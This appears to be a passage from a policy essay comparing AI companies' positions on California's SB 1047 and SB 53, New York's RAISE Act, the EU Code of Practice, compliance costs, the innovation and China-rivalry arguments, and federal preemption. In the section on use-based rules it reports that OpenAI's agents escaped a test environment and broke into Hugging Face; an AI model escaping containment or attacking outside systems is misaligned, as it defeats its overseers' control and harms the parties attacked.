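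The two bills differ most in how they treat the start-up. SB 1047 would have given it the same duties as the large company, including a yearly outside audit. SB 53 requires it to publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The start-up does not need a safety framework until the year after its revenue passes $500 million.

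If the cost of computing halved, the start-up's training run would cost $75 million and fall outside SB 1047, although the model would be just as capable. SB 53 would still cover the model.

The firm adapting an open model is far below SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold, and it would come under SB 53 only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations itself. But SB 1047 would also have required the original developer to assess how others might modify its model. That requirement matters much more to a company that releases its weights, such as Meta, than to one that keeps them closed.

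### The objections to SB 1047

SB 1047 would have placed most of its duties on developers before any harm occurred. Before training began, they would have needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. They would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

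Meta mainly questioned whether the bill was suitable. In a June 2024 letter, its deputy chief privacy officer for policy, Rob Sherman, accused legislators of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because there were no agreed benchmarks for the safety tests in the bill. Safety testing was immature, but the bill let each developer design its own procedure. A month earlier in Seoul, Meta had also promised to assess its models against thresholds for severe risk, so it evidently thought some useful testing was possible.

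Sherman also objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". The bill as passed partly addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to recall weights others had downloaded. Meta would still have had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not cause critical harm, which is hard when it cannot monitor them.

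In its July letter, Anthropic mainly argued that the state could get the same safety with less interference by letting companies write their own plans and holding them liable if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe. It opposed large penalties before any harm had occurred, because regulators might require the wrong measures. It had spent months refining its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product.

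Anthropic's letter did not resolve two weaknesses in this kind of deterrence. A company cannot pay for the largest catastrophes, so the threat of liability may not make it careful enough. The threat also works badly on a company that thinks a catastrophe very unlikely. Anthropic presented it as an advantage that sceptics could choose not to prepare for risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril", but the public would share that peril.

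In OpenAI's letter of 21 August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, hardly discussed proportionality. He wrote that frontier models raised questions of national security and competitiveness that belonged with the federal government. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and a proposed board only as examples of work that states should not do. The Future of Life Institute's summary, in which OpenAI objected to outside evaluations and incident reporting, does not match the letter.

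### The amendments and final positions

Legislators amended the bill in mid-August. They replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning an open model, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. Wiener said the changes addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others. The final 2024 text met some of Anthropic's requests, and Anthropic got more of what it wanted the next year.

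| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but another agency took some of its powers | No such division |
| Let companies decide what their safety plans contain | Detailed requirements and a yearly audit | Ten required topics; the company decides its approach to each |
| Count the quality of a plan when deciding liability for a catastrophe | Included | Not included |
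| Allow 15 days to report incidents, not 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Kept | Not included |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed | Not included |

Anthropic had promised to support the bill only if legislators made all the changes it proposed. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this". It thought companies like itself could manage the burden, but worried that auditors would face unclear standards and that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred. Anthropic offered arguments to help Newsom decide but did not ask him to sign.

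Elon Musk also hedged his support. He wrote on X that the decision was a tough call but that, "all things considered", California should probably pass the bill. He compared AI with any other product that might endanger the public. Musk ran xAI, so his post is the closest thing to a position from that company.

The other companies did not come to support the bill. Google had registered as opposed unless amended and Meta as having "concerns", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. A Microsoft lobbyist told The Nation (2024) that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. According to The Nation, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill. Anthropic itself thought the bill would probably do more good than harm.

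### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Wiener shifted from direct mandates towards disclosure, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Anthropic (2025) endorsed the resulting bill, SB 53, on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is consistent with its earlier requests, but the law leaves out a part of the company's proposal that it had considered essential. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic warned that disclosure alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. It wanted a stronger incentive, such as liability for catastrophes. SB 53 allows penalties for a company that breaks its own framework, but it doesn't make a company more liable for having a weak one.

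OpenAI took no clear public position on SB 53, but asked Newsom to align California's rules with federal and international ones instead of adding to them. According to the Future of Life Institute, it warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". After the legislature passed the bill, Meta called it a step in the right direction with room for improvement. TechNet opposed the bill as too broad and warned that the disclosures it required could expose trade secrets.

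New York's RAISE Act changed more than the companies' arguments did. Besides dropping the audits, the amendments that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 removed a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and ended coverage of some models trained by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model using a larger one or its outputs. Andrews writes in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

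OpenAI and Anthropic have since welcomed the law, saying it is good for two large states to have similar rules, according to 張 (2026) in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*. 張 also reports that both companies, along with Google and Meta, had lobbied against the act for a year, but gives no source for this. The documented opposition came mostly from trade groups. If the companies did change sides, it may be because the act had become much weaker, so their support doesn't show much about what they would accept beyond California's rules. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with the state by then.

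### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models fall under the AI Act's strictest duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. Signatories get a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act.

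xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and that the copyright rules went too far. So xAI accepted the chapter written for the most dangerous models and rejected the two that apply to every developer of general-purpose models. This fits Musk's support for SB 1047, which also dealt with catastrophic risk.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the Act required. The second objection is a form of the necessity test, since a code meant to help companies follow a law should not add duties to it. The refusal did not free Meta from the Act's own duties, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* makes clear.

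| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Benefits likely outweighed costs | Endorsed | Welcomed after amendment | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to align with federal and global rules | Welcomed after amendment | Signed |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | Trade group opposed | Trade groups opposed | Signed |
| Meta | Registered "concerns" | Qualified approval after passage | Trade groups opposed | Refused |
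| Microsoft | Neutral | No known position | Trade group opposed | Signed |
| xAI | Musk supported it | No known position | No known position | Signed one chapter |

### Is size a good guide to danger?

Companies that want to exempt small developers assume that they pose little risk. California's legislators were not fully convinced, and wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require another law.

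Better algorithms can make a compute threshold outdated. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations to produce would take only about 10²⁵ two years later, well below the threshold. Distillation has a similar effect, because it lets a small model acquire some of a larger one's abilities with less compute. Legislators can lower a threshold in response, but they have struggled to decide who should have that power. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute figure, which Andreessen Horowitz attacked as unchecked discretion. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027.

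A compute threshold is still defensible, because new dangerous abilities usually appear first in the models that take the most computation to train. Finding these abilities early gives governments some time to prepare before smaller developers catch up. The threshold only has to identify which models are worth examining, and the examination can then show whether they are dangerous.

The revenue threshold is harder to defend. In the example above, a start-up that spent $150 million training one model is exempt from writing a safety framework. In reply to a similar point, Andreessen Horowitz said that start-ups spend most of their money on computing and have little left for lawyers. That may justify a simpler framework or a longer deadline, but it is a weak reason to require no framework at all. Few start-ups train models this large, so covering them would add little to the industry's total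 burden.

Regulation may also indirectly burden companies that are exempt from it. Frazier notes that start-ups dispute that revenue thresholds free them from compliance costs. Under SB 1047, for instance, a start-up that relied on another company's model could have lost access to it if a court had ordered the model shut down.

### What rules on uses would miss

Rules on how people use a model work well when the harm depends on the setting. An employer that screens applicants with a model can check its own results for bias, while the developer cannot foresee every way employers might use it. But some of the most serious risks arise before anyone outside the company uses the model. A thief could steal the weights during development, or a model could escape its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did before breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026. A law that covered only customers' uses of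 a model would have imposed no duties on OpenAI in that case.

Andreessen Horowitz argued that existing law already punishes people who build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. That is true, but criminal punishment comes after the harm and does not require developers to take precautions. In its July letter, Anthropic gave a good reason to require them. A developer can train a model to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, whereas a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from planning one on its machine. SB 53 partly reflects this reasoning, since it requires large developers' frameworks to cover risks from models they use only internally.

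### Can "proportionate" describe almost any rule?

The word "proportionate" is too vague to settle an argument. Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz both weighed SB 1047's benefits against its drawbacks within three weeks of each other and came to opposite conclusions. Legislators amended the bill in between, but the main disagreement was about the size of the risk. Anthropic expected serious misuse of AI perhaps in as little as one to three years. NetChoice and its co-signatories stressed that nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties, and quoted a research finding that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills".

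Later events support Anthropic's estimate, at least for hacking. The Hugging Face attack came less than two years after Anthropic's letter, although it did no known damage on the scale that SB 1047 addressed. A rule that seemed excessive in 2024 could therefore be proportionate now.

A company's claim about proportionality can be tested only if the company says how large it thinks the risk is, what the rule would cost, and which milder rule would work as well. Anthropic came closest in 2024, when it proposed specific amendments and said roughly when it expected the danger to arrive, though it gave no figure for the costs. Companies have been less forthcoming since. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say clearly how great the risk of catastrophic harm was, according to 張. They also would not promise to automatically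 hold back any model that failed an independent safety test.

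## The argument that regulation slows innovation

AI companies that call a rule disproportionate often mean that it would slow innovation. Their argument has three premises: the rule adds cost or delay, the cost or delay reduces useful innovation, and the lost innovation is worth more than the harm the rule would prevent. The argument fails if any of these is false. A rule that adds almost no cost or delay won't slow innovation much, and even an expensive rule can be worthwhile if it prevents a disaster.

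Companies have asserted each premise. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that in 2025 OpenAI told the federal government that state laws "could impose burdensome compliance requirements", and Google complained that policymakers often ignored the harm misguided regulation does to innovation. Mark Zuckerberg asserted the third premise in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, writing that the long-term answer to risks from scientific discovery is to accelerate science rather than slow it down.

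Companies often add that if rules slow American developers, Chinese developers will take the lead, and that this loss would outweigh the rules' benefits. Zuckerberg wrote that slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership, and in some cases might give the lead away. At the time, the government was asking companies for up to 30 days to test frontier models before release. Zuckerberg has also used this argument against other policies. His notes for a 2018 Senate hearing warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

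### What compliance costs

The Future Society, a policy group that wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with the toughest draft then under negotiation for general-purpose models in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, it assumed five extra staff working on tests for three months, an outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total was about €0.8 million, or 1.34% of the investment needed to build the model. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the cost rose to about €1.4 million but fell to 0.07% of the investment, because much of the work costs the same whatever the model's size.

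These percentages are probably too low. The investment figure includes the price of the chips, which a company can reuse for later models. According to the forum post *SB 53 FAQs*, experts estimate that a single training run at California's 10²⁶ threshold would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. If the run cost $80 million, €1.4 million would be about 2% of it. The Future Society's estimate also left out safety work that developers were already doing, and it was based on a draft of the Act, not the final version.

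The best-documented American estimate concerns a 2024 proposal that developers of advanced models report to the Commerce Department every quarter. Officials expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across no more than 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) recounts that the US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called this estimate far too low. The only dollar figure from industry in Rinehart's account, $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, came from the head of a firm that helps shops accept cryptocurrency payments, not from a frontier developer.

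Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours. Their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. This is weak evidence, because nobody had yet complied with the rule and the chatbots had no records to learn from. But even 1,140 hours at $395 an hour, the highest wage Rinehart uses, comes to only about $450,000.

Frontier developers can easily afford such sums. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes a forecast that a frontier model trained in 2024 would cost around $1 billion, and a next-generation model around $10 billion. Meta planned to spend as much as $135 billion on AI in 2026, according to *Meta Is Delaying Its ‘Superintelligent’ AI Model After Performance Issues* (Small, 2026). Even if compliance cost a hundred times The Future Society's estimate, it would take only about 0.1% of Meta's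 planned spending.

Companies already do some of the work that regulation requires. Under New York's RAISE Act, a developer that puts the required information in a system card has met the duty to publish a transparency report, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Start-ups face a different problem, the cost of compliance. The highest published estimates concern the EU's rules on high-risk systems, a category that includes systems for screening job applicants. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the cost for one such system at roughly $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year after that. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's cost.

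The table compares three of these estimates with a $1 billion training run and with the yearly budget of an imaginary start-up that sells a hiring tool built on another company's model.

| Rule | Estimated cost | Share of a $1 billion training run | Share of a $5 million start-up budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU draft rules for the largest models (The Future Society) | About €1.4 million per model | About 0.15% | Would not apply |
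| Proposed US reporting rule (highest figure in Rinehart) | $815,500 a year | 0.08% | Would not apply |
| EU rules for one high-risk system (German estimate) | About $600,000 to start | 0.06% | 12% |

The cost objection is therefore much stronger against rules on how people use AI than against rules on frontier models. This is awkward for OpenAI and Google, which have both argued for putting duties on particular uses or on the firms that build on their models, because doing so would shift the cost to companies less able to pay it.

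Rules on uses also reach far more companies. California's official assessment of its new privacy rules put the cost of letting consumers opt out of automated decisions at no more than $32,810 per business in the first year. But up to 52,326 businesses might have to comply, and the official first-year total was $835 million. The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice expected its safety chapter to cover only 5 to 15 companies at a time, according to the think tank interface. If 15 developers each spent €1.4 million, the total would be €21 million.

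### The cost of waiting

None of these estimates includes the cost of releasing a product late, which could be much larger, so companies have good reason to worry more about a waiting period than about paperwork. If a company with $10 billion in annual revenue expects a new model to raise that by 20%, each month of delay would cost it about $167 million in sales, roughly a hundred times what The Future Society expected compliance to cost.

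Most of the rules that AI companies have opposed, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, let a developer release a model without waiting for permission. The argument from delay applies to the MONITOR Act's approval requirement and to the government's present reviews. It applies to a disclosure law only if preparing the documents delays a launch.

How long a review takes also depends on who carries it out. The US Food and Drug Administration took a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug before 1992. In 1992, Congress set targets for the agency's decisions and let it charge drug companies fees to pay for reviewers. The median was 9.9 months in the most recent period Abiri cites, which ended in 2022. Other reforms also sped up reviews, so the fees do not explain the whole fall. The case still suggests that a company worried about delay should want a well-staffed regulator.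 However, the Commerce Department's testing body has had a fraction of the money that outside experts thought it needed.

### Innovation under other rules

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, provides some of the best evidence that regulation can reduce innovation. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After the law took effect in May 2018, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of how developers enter the market and what users choose, the paper estimates that the law would eventually reduce the value consumers got from apps by about a third.

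The loss of new apps matters most, because nobody can tell in advance which few will become popular. A law that halves the number of new apps probably also prevents some popular ones. However, the study compares the periods before and after the law, so it cannot fully separate the law's effects from other changes in the app store. Its estimate also leaves out the value of better privacy.

The GDPR applied to almost anyone who handled Europeans' personal data, including a student with a single app. A frontier law that covers 15 companies could not deter small developers in the same way. The GDPR result is a better guide to what might happen if lawmakers put heavy duties on every business that uses AI.

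US banking rules show the same pattern. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was meant to restrain the largest banks, but Abiri cites research that it raised the banking sector's costs by more than $50 billion a year. In a survey of small banks, 90% reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages or credit lines. The banks were describing their own burdens and may have exaggerated them, but customers are worse off when a bank drops a product they use.

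Other rules have helped new companies. In 2015 Britain's financial regulator proposed a "sandbox" in which selected firms could test new products on real customers under its supervision. Firms joined in successive groups, so Cornelli and colleagues (2024), cited by Abiri, could compare those that had entered with those that had not. They found that entering increased the amount a firm raised by 15% and made it 50% more likely to raise any funding. Investors may have treated the regulator's attention as a sign that a firm was sound.

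A much larger figure is often cited alongside this one: firms that completed testing received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. That comparison is far weaker evidence, because the regulator chose promising firms and only successful ones finished. Even the better study shows the benefit of help from a regulator, not of strict safety duties. A sandbox would be a useful model for a start-up selling AI to hospitals, but we can learn little from it about whether OpenAI would innovate more under an audit requirement.

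Strict rules can encourage innovation when they create demand for a product. California required carmakers to sell a growing number of zero-emission vehicles, and Tesla earned money by selling credits to carmakers that fell short. A law that required developers to contain their agents securely might similarly create a market for better containment. Abiri cites Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), who reviewed research on environmental regulation and concluded that such regulation usually had small effects on competitiveness and could lead companies to develop cleaner technologies.

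Abiri goes further and concludes that the conflict between regulation and innovation is largely an illusion, but some of the evidence for this does not concern AI regulation. Abiri presents one survey as early data from AI-specific rules, though it was about digital assets, which mostly means cryptocurrencies. In that survey, 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth. Abiri also cites IBM's report that new data standards cut the time it needed to approve outside data by 58%. Those standards came from industry, and IBM was assessing its own programme.

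These cases suggest that whether the second premise holds depends on the rule. Broad duties with fixed costs tend to hurt small firms, while narrow duties that apply only to a few rich companies are much less likely to.

### Weighing the loss against the harm

Even if a rule slows innovation, it may prevent more harm than the delay causes. Suppose a required review causes a month's delay, which costs society $200 million in lost benefits. If the worst plausible accident would do $1 billion of damage, the review would have to cut its probability by 20 percentage points to justify the delay, which few reviews could do. If the accident would do $100 billion of damage, a cut of 0.2 percentage points would be enough.

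The result therefore depends mostly on how likely and how large the worst accidents are. Zuckerberg wrote that falling behind would "almost certainly" be a bigger national security problem than any specific issue in AI's development, but he did not estimate the size of either problem.

He gave more of an argument on biological weapons. He wrote that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have seldom caused serious trouble, perhaps because there is little money in it. He argued that companies should keep reducing the risk, and change strategy if harmful cases start to appear. But the history he relies on comes from a time when such work required scarce expertise, which AI might make common. Waiting for harmful cases is reasonable when harms start small and are reversible, but it is a poor approach to an engineered pandemic because the first case could be the disaster.

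Zuckerberg also has a fair point that if AI helps to discover medicines, slower progress would lead to deaths as well as financial losses. But a one-month wait before a model's release would not usually delay a medicine by more than a month, and researchers could have access during the review. A rule that permanently slowed model development would do much more harm.

### Would a delay hand the lead to China?

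Abiri calls the rivalry argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three assumptions behind it: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter in the race, and that the security gained by being first exceeds the danger of developing AI with few safeguards.

Abiri disputes the first assumption by pointing out how quickly Chinese developers caught up. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. The gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 over roughly the same period. China achieved this with about a tenth of America's AI computing capacity and far less private investment.

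These figures predate several generations of models, and they probably make the two countries look closer than they were. As both countries approach a perfect score on a test, the gap between their scores shrinks even if one is still much better at harder tasks. Following is also easier than leading, so a country that catches up quickly may still be unable to overtake. But Zuckerberg, like Abiri, describes leads in AI as short. In August 2026 he said innovations are copied within months and called even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable".

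Abiri and Zuckerberg draw opposite conclusions from how short a lead can be. Abiri argues that a lead that will disappear within months is not worth a lasting loss of safety. Zuckerberg argues that each month is a larger part of a short lead. This is the best reply to Abiri, and it is partly right, because a one-month delay would use up half of a two-month lead but only a small fraction of a two-year one.

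The reply is weaker than it seems because delays before release do not add up from one model to the next. Suppose an American company releases a model every six months and a Chinese rival matches each one two months later. If the government takes a month to review every release, the American company's lead in released models falls to one month and stays there, as long as it works on its next model during the review. A rule that slowed development itself by 10% would be more serious, because the company would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year and its two-month lead would disappear in 20 months.

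Delaying a release also does not deprive the government of the model. Officials could use it during the review to find and fix weaknesses in critical systems, and Zuckerberg himself proposes giving them access to models still in training. The loss from a short review would be mostly commercial, because customers might switch to a Chinese model in the meantime.

Companies also accept delays for their own reasons. In March 2026 Small reported that Meta had postponed a new model, code-named Avocado, until at least May because it did worse than rivals' models on internal tests. The United States kept its lead despite the postponement, since other American companies were ahead of Meta. The national lead depends on the strongest American developer, so a company well behind that developer cannot treat its own delay as a national loss. A delay imposed on all American developers at once could still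 do harm.

Zuckerberg qualifies his claim in the same Meta essay, writing that taking more time to reduce new risks may be safer if American companies extend their lead by more than a few months. He therefore objects to a fixed waiting period for every model but accepts that some delays may be justified. He does not say how long the current lead is or who should decide when it is long enough.

China's rules also weaken the rivalry argument. Since 2023 the country has required security assessments before companies offer generative AI to the public. Baidu had to hold back Ernie Bot for about six months while officials completed their assessment. Later reviews were often quicker, and by March 2025 the authorities had registered 346 services. Most of the narrowing that Abiri describes happened while these rules were in force, so compulsory review evidently did not stop Chinese developers from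 catching up.

However, China's rules focus heavily on political content, and China has relaxed some of them to help its industry. The final 2023 measures dropped a broad licensing requirement that had been in the draft. Abiri sees this as part of a trap in which each country weakens its rules because it fears the other will. If both do so, neither gains an advantage and both are less safe. An agreement could solve this, but only if each side could check that the other was keeping it. Without such checks, a government might reasonably refuse to adopt very burdensome safeguards alone, but it has much less reason to refuse those that would hardly affect the race, such as incident reports.

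Abiri's case is weakest in assuming that future leads will be as short as past ones. If AI begins to do most AI research, a small lead could grow. A company progressing twice as fast as its rival would extend its lead each year by a year of the rival's progress. Zuckerberg describes an extreme version, in which a system that improves its own efficiency a hundredfold could command more intelligence than everyone else combined. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before makes this concern less speculative than it was when Abiri wrote.

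But this possibility also strengthens the case for safeguards, since a model that greatly speeds up research is more dangerous if it escapes control or pursues the wrong goals. A delay before public release would barely slow such research, because companies can use their models internally first. The rivalry argument is strongest against limits on internal development, such as those the SAFE AI Act would allow, but those limits would also do the most to reduce the danger.

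### What evidence commenters give regulators

Federal agencies regularly ask the public to comment on possible rules, which gives companies a chance to support these arguments with data. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined how commenters use such data. They collected responses to 40 federal proposals and requests for information on AI from 10 agencies. After removing duplicates, mass campaigns and comments under two pages, they had 2,664 comments, 709 of them from businesses. They used language models to extract and classify the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

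For comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Businesses relied mostly on websites, and cited research articles 83% less often than websites. Universities cited about eight times as much research as businesses. Trade associations did not cite significantly more research than businesses, but they cited more than three times as many legal sources, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to their trade associations.

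The researchers expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did. About half of business comments cited the business's own work, but the differences between types of commenter were not statistically reliable. Just 38 commenters, including 10 businesses and 13 civil society groups, made 55% of all self-citations.

About 42% of citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, and this share did not differ reliably between groups either. Preprints made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38.5% for universities. That result is based on only 117 business citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as a question for further study.

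The study undermines one theory of regulatory capture, that companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. In these comments, companies cited less evidence than most of their opponents did. Tran and colleagues add that this conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they suggest may be a way to delay rules. Their data cannot show that the calls are meant to delay rules, because they counted citations without checking whether the sources supported the claims, and their business category includes many firms that do not develop AI.

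Counting citations also misses the evidence that companies are best placed to provide. A developer could give officials new information without citing anyone by reporting how many staff hours an audit took or how many days a government review added to a launch. In a survey, former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. For frontier AI, such figures from developers would be far more useful than the estimates from draft laws and chatbots that the debate over cost now relies on.

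## The argument for one national rule instead of many state rules

Even AI companies that accept some regulation usually want it to come from Congress rather than fifty state legislatures. They argue that a frontier model is the same product in every state, and that complying with dozens of different laws would be slow and expensive. Critics reply that Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so blocking state laws now would leave no binding rules.

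### Floors and ceilings

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. Congress can also bar the states from regulating a subject at all. Both are forms of preemption. A federal law sets a floor if states may demand more, as with the minimum wage, and a ceiling if they may not.

Deadlines for reporting serious incidents show the difference. California gives developers 15 days, while Illinois gives them 72 hours, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours in an emergency. The table shows how a seven-day deadline set by Congress would affect the ordinary deadlines.

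| Federal law | California | Illinois | A state with no law of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 72 hours | No deadline |
| Seven days, as a floor | 7 days | 72 hours | 7 days |
| Seven days, as a floor and a ceiling | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Ban on state rules, with no federal deadline | No deadline | No deadline | No deadline |

A company that reports emergencies within 24 hours and all other serious incidents within 72 hours satisfies both states. Their laws differ but do not conflict, and the extra work is little more than filing a second form. State laws would conflict if one state required developers to publish an evaluator's full findings and another prohibited publishing anything that could help a weapon maker. No company could obey both, and Congress would have good reason to step in.

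Companies would get the single rule they want only if the national rule were a ceiling, which would require Illinois to give up its stricter rule. If the national rule were a floor, a company operating nationwide would still have to meet Illinois's deadline.

States use preemption too. California's *SB 53* overrides city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. But California set a statewide standard at the same time, whereas several federal proposals that companies have supported would have removed state rules without adding any federal duties.

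### How large is the patchwork?

Companies usually support the patchwork argument by citing the number of state AI bills. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) said 1,000 were moving through state legislatures that year, and asked readers to imagine the Space Race if state rules had held back work on transistors. The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) reports that states introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 but enacted only 145, or 12%.

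Most of those laws have little to do with how a company trains or tests a frontier model. Only California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risk from such models, and the three are very similar. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) found that California and New York define catastrophic risk identically. CSIS found that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts shared the same core priorities. Developers therefore face rules closer to one law with local variations than to fifty different regimes, although that could change if more states write their own.

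*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents start-ups, adds that laws on the largest models also affect the small companies that build on them. That is plausible, but an equally strict national law would affect those companies the same way, so this is an objection to strict rules, whichever government writes them.

A better argument is that the federal government, rather than any one state, should decide for the country. Developers cannot easily make a different model for each state, so the strictest state may in practice set the rule for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. Federal officials also have classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers that state officials lack. Frazier, testifying at a congressional hearing on state AI laws, drew on Hamilton and Madison to argue that threats to national security and the economy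 make frontier models a federal matter.

The argument for one national rule is a good reason for Congress to pass a law. It is a weaker reason to stop states from passing their own laws before then, because Congress can override a state law at any time. Companies do have reason to doubt that a deadlocked Congress would quickly override a bad one.

### The case against preemption

State lawmakers point to what happened when Congress largely left social media alone. Moore and Blessing (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican, wrote to Congress that letting Silicon Valley write its own rules had left the industry unaccountable. They were objecting to the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026, which would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of any AI model. A total of 203 legislators from 42 states signed the letter (Office of Senator Michael Moore,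 *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, 2026).

The draft would also have created a federal framework, so frontier models would still have had rules. But if Congress overrides state laws on every model and regulates only the largest, it removes protections that it does not replace. Tech Oversight (2026) warned that preemption could threaten laws far from frontier safety, such as a Massachusetts law against deepfake pornography and several states' design rules for children's products. How realistic this threat is depends on the wording, since an override limited to catastrophic risk would not affect such laws.

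A single national rule could also be weaker than the state rules it replaces. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from requiring more, Illinois would lose its mandatory audit.

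### What companies asked for in March 2025

The second Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in early 2025 and received more than 8,700 submissions, according to TechTarget. Preemption of state laws was a main theme, but not all of the largest developers asked for it.

OpenAI proposed giving companies relief from state rules on the security of frontier models if they voluntarily shared information with the federal government and let agencies test their models (Lehane, 2025). Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, counted 781 state AI bills so far that year, but his only example of a rule to override was California's SB 1047, which had been vetoed. No state had yet enacted a comparable law.

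Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, noted that OpenAI had been calling for legislation a year or two earlier, and that most leading developers had already promised this kind of testing under President Biden. States would have lost the power to regulate frontier safety, and the federal government would have gained little beyond what companies had already offered. A company that declined to take part would have had no federal duties.

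Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asked for broader preemption, covering state laws "that affect frontier AI models". A state law on chatbots or hiring tools could affect a frontier model without being about its security, so Google's wording might have covered many laws that OpenAI's would not. Google wanted a national framework to replace the preempted laws but did not specify any duties for developers. It accepted that governments might regulate particular uses of AI, in proportion to the risk and only where demonstrably necessary.

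IBM also wanted Congress to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). Meta did not publicise its proposals, and Microsoft had not published its full submission when Meyer compared the companies' proposals.

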